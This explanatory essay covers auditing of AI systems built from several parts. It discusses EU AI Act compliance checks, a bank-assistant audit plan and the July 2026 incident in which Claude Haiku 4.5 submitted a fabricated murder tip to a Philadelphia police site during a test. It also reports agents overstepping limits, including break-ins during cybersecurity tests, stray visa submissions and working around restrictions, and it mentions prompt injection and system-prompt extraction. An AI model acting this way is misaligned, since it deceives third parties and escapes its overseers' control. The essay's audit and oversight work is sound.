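Suppose a lender has a language model summarise applicants' bank statements and a conventional model score the summaries. One applicant moves £1,000 a month between two of their own accounts, and the summary counts it as income. The scoring model and every later step work correctly on that figure, so the lender grants a loan that the applicant can't afford. If an auditor replays the decision from the stored summary, the score and the action will both match the log, so the auditor has to start from the bank statement to find the error.

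Separate tests of the two models could easily miss this. The scoring model's developers probably tested it on clean data, without the summariser's mistakes. The summariser's test may report only an average, which doesn't show who is affected. If the summariser misreads 20 of 1,000 statements, it is 98% accurate, but if all 20 belong to the 100 self-employed applicants, it is wrong about a fifth of them. Uncertainty can also be lost when one component passes its output to the next. A summary might say that an applicant "appears to have no missed payments" because the statement covers only two months, and the next program might store this as "missed payments: 0".

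Component tests can also exaggerate a problem, because many errors don't change the outcome. A misreading that adds five points to a score changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise have fallen just short of the threshold. An auditor can measure this by inserting known errors into the summaries, such as an extra zero on an income, and counting how many change the final decision.

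### What audits of whole systems cover

The August 2026 review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* searched for AI audits that examine how parts work together and found 58 among 4,259 documents. It distinguishes three kinds of connection: between the components of one system, between a system and the people and organisation around it, and between two AI systems. Its example of the third kind is much like the lender's arrangement: a language model summarises patient records, and a second model uses the summaries to predict clinical risk.

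Aircraft makers have audited such connections since the 1960s. The review cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as failures of integration: Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in handling the resulting errors. It also borrows four common faults from aerospace, all of which could occur at the lender:

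- **Poor sequencing:** the assistant tells a customer "approved" before the score arrives.
- **Thin safety margins:** the lender drops a manual check because the old summariser rarely made mistakes, then installs a new one.
- **Missing warnings:** the credit bureau's service fails, the software uses a default score, and nobody hears about it.
- **Unexpected inputs:** an applicant's document contains an instruction, and the language model follows it.

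Few of the 58 documents test for faults like these. About two-thirds propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only 10% assess whether connected parts are compatible, and 7% assess whether somebody clearly has authority over the decisions. Some treat auditing the model as auditing the whole system. For example, one study is presented as an audit of systems that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, but it measures only the model's accuracy.

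Audits of connections between two AI systems were the weakest. They usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers. Dependence on a supplier is itself a risk, and testing a model's answers would not predict a sudden loss of access. The review mentions Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

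The review's searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so it misses two years of work on agents and any audits that companies kept private. Its percentages describe published research better than they describe current practice.

### Seven gaps in the EU AI Act

Paul and Nandy tried to turn the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act into tests that software can run. They found seven places where the text is hard to apply to a generative system.

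| Gap | What the Act asks for | Difficulty with a generative system | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeatable outputs | Appropriate management of data (Article 10) | The same question can retrieve different passages and get different answers | 7 on the origin of data, shared with the next gap |
| Origin of training data | A general description (Article 11) and a summary from the model's developer (Article 53) | The firm using the model never had the developer's data, and its own documents may change daily | Shared with the gap above |
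| Continuous compliance | Continuous risk management (Article 9) | New instructions or documents change behaviour but may not count as a "substantial modification" that requires reassessment | 8 on risks, shared with new abilities |
| Oversight at speed | People who can oversee the system and intervene (Article 14) | An agent can act before anyone could review it | 7 |
| Open-ended robustness | "Appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The Act gives no number, and possible outputs are unlimited | 9 |
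| New abilities | A list of foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Some abilities appear only after training or wide use | Shared with continuous compliance |
| Fairness of text | A search for possible biases (Article 10) | Bias may lie in tone or emphasis, with no fixed outcome to compare | 5 |

Another seven checks cover logging for all the gaps, for a total of 43. Some run before the operator releases a new version, others determine whether the release can go ahead, and the rest run while the system is in use. Each returns a pass or a fail and stores the evidence under the relevant article. Paul and Nandy chose gaps that existing software can check and acknowledge that there are others, so passing all 43 checks doesn't establish compliance with the whole Act.

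Where the Act is vague, the operator has to state a number and justify it. For robustness, the required pass rate is either a minimum for the field or the rate the provider claimed in its documents minus a tolerated decline, whichever is higher. If the provider claimed its system resists 95% of attacks, the tolerated decline is three points, and the minimum is 90%, the system has to resist 92%. A provider that claimed 85% would only have to meet the 90% minimum. Providers therefore have an incentive to make modest claims, and the required rate depends heavily on who sets the minimum.

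To test fairness, the software sends paired prompts that differ in a detail such as the customer's age or income. It then compares eight features of the answers, including how strongly they recommend something, how they balance caution against opportunity, and how many figures they give. This makes the vague duty to be fair testable, though Paul and Nandy acknowledge that it will miss any bias outside those eight features.

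### When to reassess and who should review

Five signals can trigger a reassessment: a shift in the system's outputs over 24 hours, a change in the documents it searches, new standing instructions, a change to an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights), or a new ability found in monthly tests. The least serious signals lead to automatic robustness tests within four hours. More serious ones also require people to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new ability requires a full reassessment.

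This would catch many changes that an annual audit misses, and it is quick enough to repeat often, since the robustness tests took 32 minutes on one of the systems in the trial. But those tests mainly use attacks and deceptive questions, so a system could still pass them if new documents made it give wrong answers to ordinary questions. An operator should therefore also rerun a fixed set of ordinary questions.

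Paul and Nandy propose three modes of human oversight, depending on how independently the system acts and how serious the action is:

- **Synchronous:** the system waits for a person's approval. This is for actions that nobody can reverse.
- **Asynchronous:** the system acts immediately, and a person reviews the action within a set time. This suits reversible actions with moderate risk.
- **Statistical:** the system acts alone, and people review a sample large enough to detect a stated decline in quality.

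The checks also compare the number of waiting cases with the number of reviewers. Without this comparison, an operator could promise to review everything within a day and then fall behind.

### The test on two deployments

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. One was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. It searched 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 questions a day. The other wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day.

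The manual audit found eight problems with the chatbot and four with the marketing system, and the automated checks found the same twelve. For example, the chatbot's operator had no record of where a third of its extra training examples came from. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its standing instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. The marketing system's filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of 150 subtly misleading ones.

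In the trial, Paul and Nandy measured a rise in invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, while the operator rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks. (Their rise from 4% to 9% was hypothetical.) If each measured figure comes from one run, the 95% interval for the increase is about 1 to 7 percentage points. One run of 500 questions can't give exactly 7.1%, though, so that figure may be an average or an approximation. The new documents are a plausible cause, but the operator also edited the standing instructions three times over eight weeks, and those edits may have contributed if the two periods overlapped.

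Another finding from the checks was that the operator reviewed far too few answers, 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 a day, to detect a 5% decline in quality with 95% confidence. Whether this is right depends on how one reads the test. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 would raise that to 95%. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points might require a sample of up to about 385. An auditor should state which of these purposes the sample serves.

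The automated audit of the chatbot took 18 hours of work, and the manual audit took 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged. Paul and Nandy don't report how long it took to write the checks and adapt them to each system, so the time saved on a first audit could be much less than 75%.

Finding all twelve problems is encouraging, but two systems are a very small sample. Even if the twelve were an independent random sample of the problems experts find, the checks could miss up to about 22% of such problems, at 95% confidence. They were not independent, since eight came from one chatbot. Both audits could also have missed the same problems. The trial is reasonable evidence that software can take over much of the evidence collection, but it doesn't show how well the 43 checks would work in a hospital or a police force. The paper treats August 2, 2026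 as the deadline for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

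Claude found a tip form on a page about a murder and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

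*Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Claude seemed to be producing only example content. If so, the text would have been harmless in a transcript, and it became a false statement to the police only when Claude submitted the form. An auditor who tested Claude's writing and the police form separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

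### Which records would have revealed it sooner

Anthropic had a transcript of the test from the start, but it was one of hundreds of millions. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, reports that this search found no further cases as severe as the known break-ins. The search may not have covered the Philadelphia transcript, or the reviewing model may have considered a false tip less severe than a break-in. Novaknown reports that the company reviewed its lower-risk tests last.

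A search for broken rules could also have missed the tip, because no instruction forbade Claude to submit the form. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, for the same reason.

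The most useful record would have been a daily list of every form the model submitted, with the web address and the text. A person reading "I recall seeing someone" beside the address PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com would have noticed the problem immediately. The list would have to include every submission, because a filter for ".gov" addresses would have missed this one. It might also have revealed other problems. Novaknown, citing other outlets, reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August.

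The police also had a record of the tip, but the name and contact fields were blank, so they didn't identify Anthropic. If test agents included a company name and contact address in everything they send, a website's owner could report a problem the next morning, as long as someone checked the spam.

A fixed deadline for telling affected organisations would help more than better records, which would not have shortened the last nine days. Anthropic says it told the police once its technical review was complete, but the police say Anthropic had shut down the test process on the day it found the tip.

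Preventing the submission would have been better than finding it quickly. Instructions alone aren't enough to do this. In a related test, Claude was told to stop before the final step but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The browser software can block every submission until a person approves it, or send the agent to a copy of the website. After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

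### An audit plan for a bank assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions and can raise a credit-card limit within two seconds. A language model reads the request and any payslip the customer uploads, and extracts the customer's income and the amount they want. A conventional model scores the customer, fixed rules grant or refuse the increase, and the language model writes the reply. The bank expects to receive 1,000 requests a day and grant 600 of them, with an average increase of £500, which adds up to £300,000 of new credit a day.

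Nobody can review a request in two seconds, so staff can't oversee these increases in real time. The bank can lower a limit again, but it can't undo what the customer has already spent. A reasonable compromise is to grant increases of up to £1,000 immediately, have staff review a sample the next day, and hold larger requests for a person's approval.

| Claim to test | Evidence | Method | Sample | Alarm | Who can stop it |
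|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases follow the bank's rules | Extracted figures, scores, rules, account changes | Automatic replay | Every decision | Any mismatch | Credit duty manager |
| The assistant reads customers' details correctly | Requests, payslips, extracted figures | People read the originals without seeing the model's figures | 1,000 random requests, plus 1,000 from customers with irregular incomes | More than four errors in either group that would change a decision | Head of credit risk |
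| Replies match what happened to the account | Replies and account records | Software compares the amounts; people check unclear cases | Every request | Any customer told of an increase that didn't happen | Credit duty manager |
| Answers to questions are right | Conversations and the bank's documents | People grade the answers | 500 random conversations a month | More than eight wrong answers | Head of customer service |
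| Names and writing style don't affect decisions | Paired requests in a copy of the system | Change one detail at a time; send each request twice to measure noise | 1,000 pairs for each detail | A statistically significant gap | Head of credit risk |
| Nobody can talk the assistant into a forbidden increase | Code, permissions, attack transcripts | Try to exceed every limit by £1; red teaming with messages and altered payslips | Every rule, and two weeks of attacks | One success | Security duty officer |
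| Customers can afford the increases | Missed payments after three, six and 12 months | Compare with similar increases that staff granted | Every increase | A sequential test shows more missed payments than the bank allows | Head of credit risk |
| Staff can switch off increases quickly | Times from drills | Unannounced drills | One each quarter, some at night | More than five minutes | Chief risk officer |

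The sample sizes depend on what the auditor wants to claim. If the auditor finds no more than four errors in 1,000 requests, they can say with 95% confidence that the assistant misreads fewer than 1% of such requests in a way that matters. A sample of 300 with no errors would support about the same claim, but an assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% would fail that test about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the larger sample. For answers to questions, up to eight errors in 500 would support a claim that fewer than 3% are wrong. For the paired requests, if 3% of pairs favoured one version and 1% the other, an auditor testing 1,000 pairs would detect the gap almost 90% of the time.

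None of these samples shows how errors pass through the system, so before launch the auditor should also insert a few hundred deliberate misreadings between the language model and the score. If the later rules catch 90% of them and the assistant misreads 1% of real requests, about one request in 1,000, or one a day, would still lead to a wrong decision. This estimate assumes the deliberate misreadings resemble real ones.

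The bank also needs automatic limits that don't depend on finding a cause. Suppose a fault raised the approval rate from 60% to 80%. A sequential test tuned to give a false alarm at most once every 100 days on average would typically need about 125 requests, or three hours, to detect it. By then, the assistant would have granted about 25 extra increases. That delay is tolerable if the increases are small, but a fault that granted the same customer dozens of increases could do much more damage in three hours. The software should allow each customer only one increase a month and stop all increases once the day's total reaches, say, £450,000.

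Approval rates would hardly change if a new version of the language model misread 2% of payslips instead of 0.2%, especially if some errors helped customers and others hurt them. The auditor should therefore repeat the reading, pairing and attack tests whenever the bank or its supplier changes the model, the standing instructions or the documents. The bank's contract should require the supplier to announce its changes in advance.

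The people in the last column need the authority to act without asking anyone, and their pay shouldn't depend on how many increases the bank grants. The switch should turn off only the increases, so the assistant can keep answering questions while requests go to staff. Evidence about missed payments will take months to arrive, so the bank could start with a maximum increase of £200 and raise it after the six-month results.
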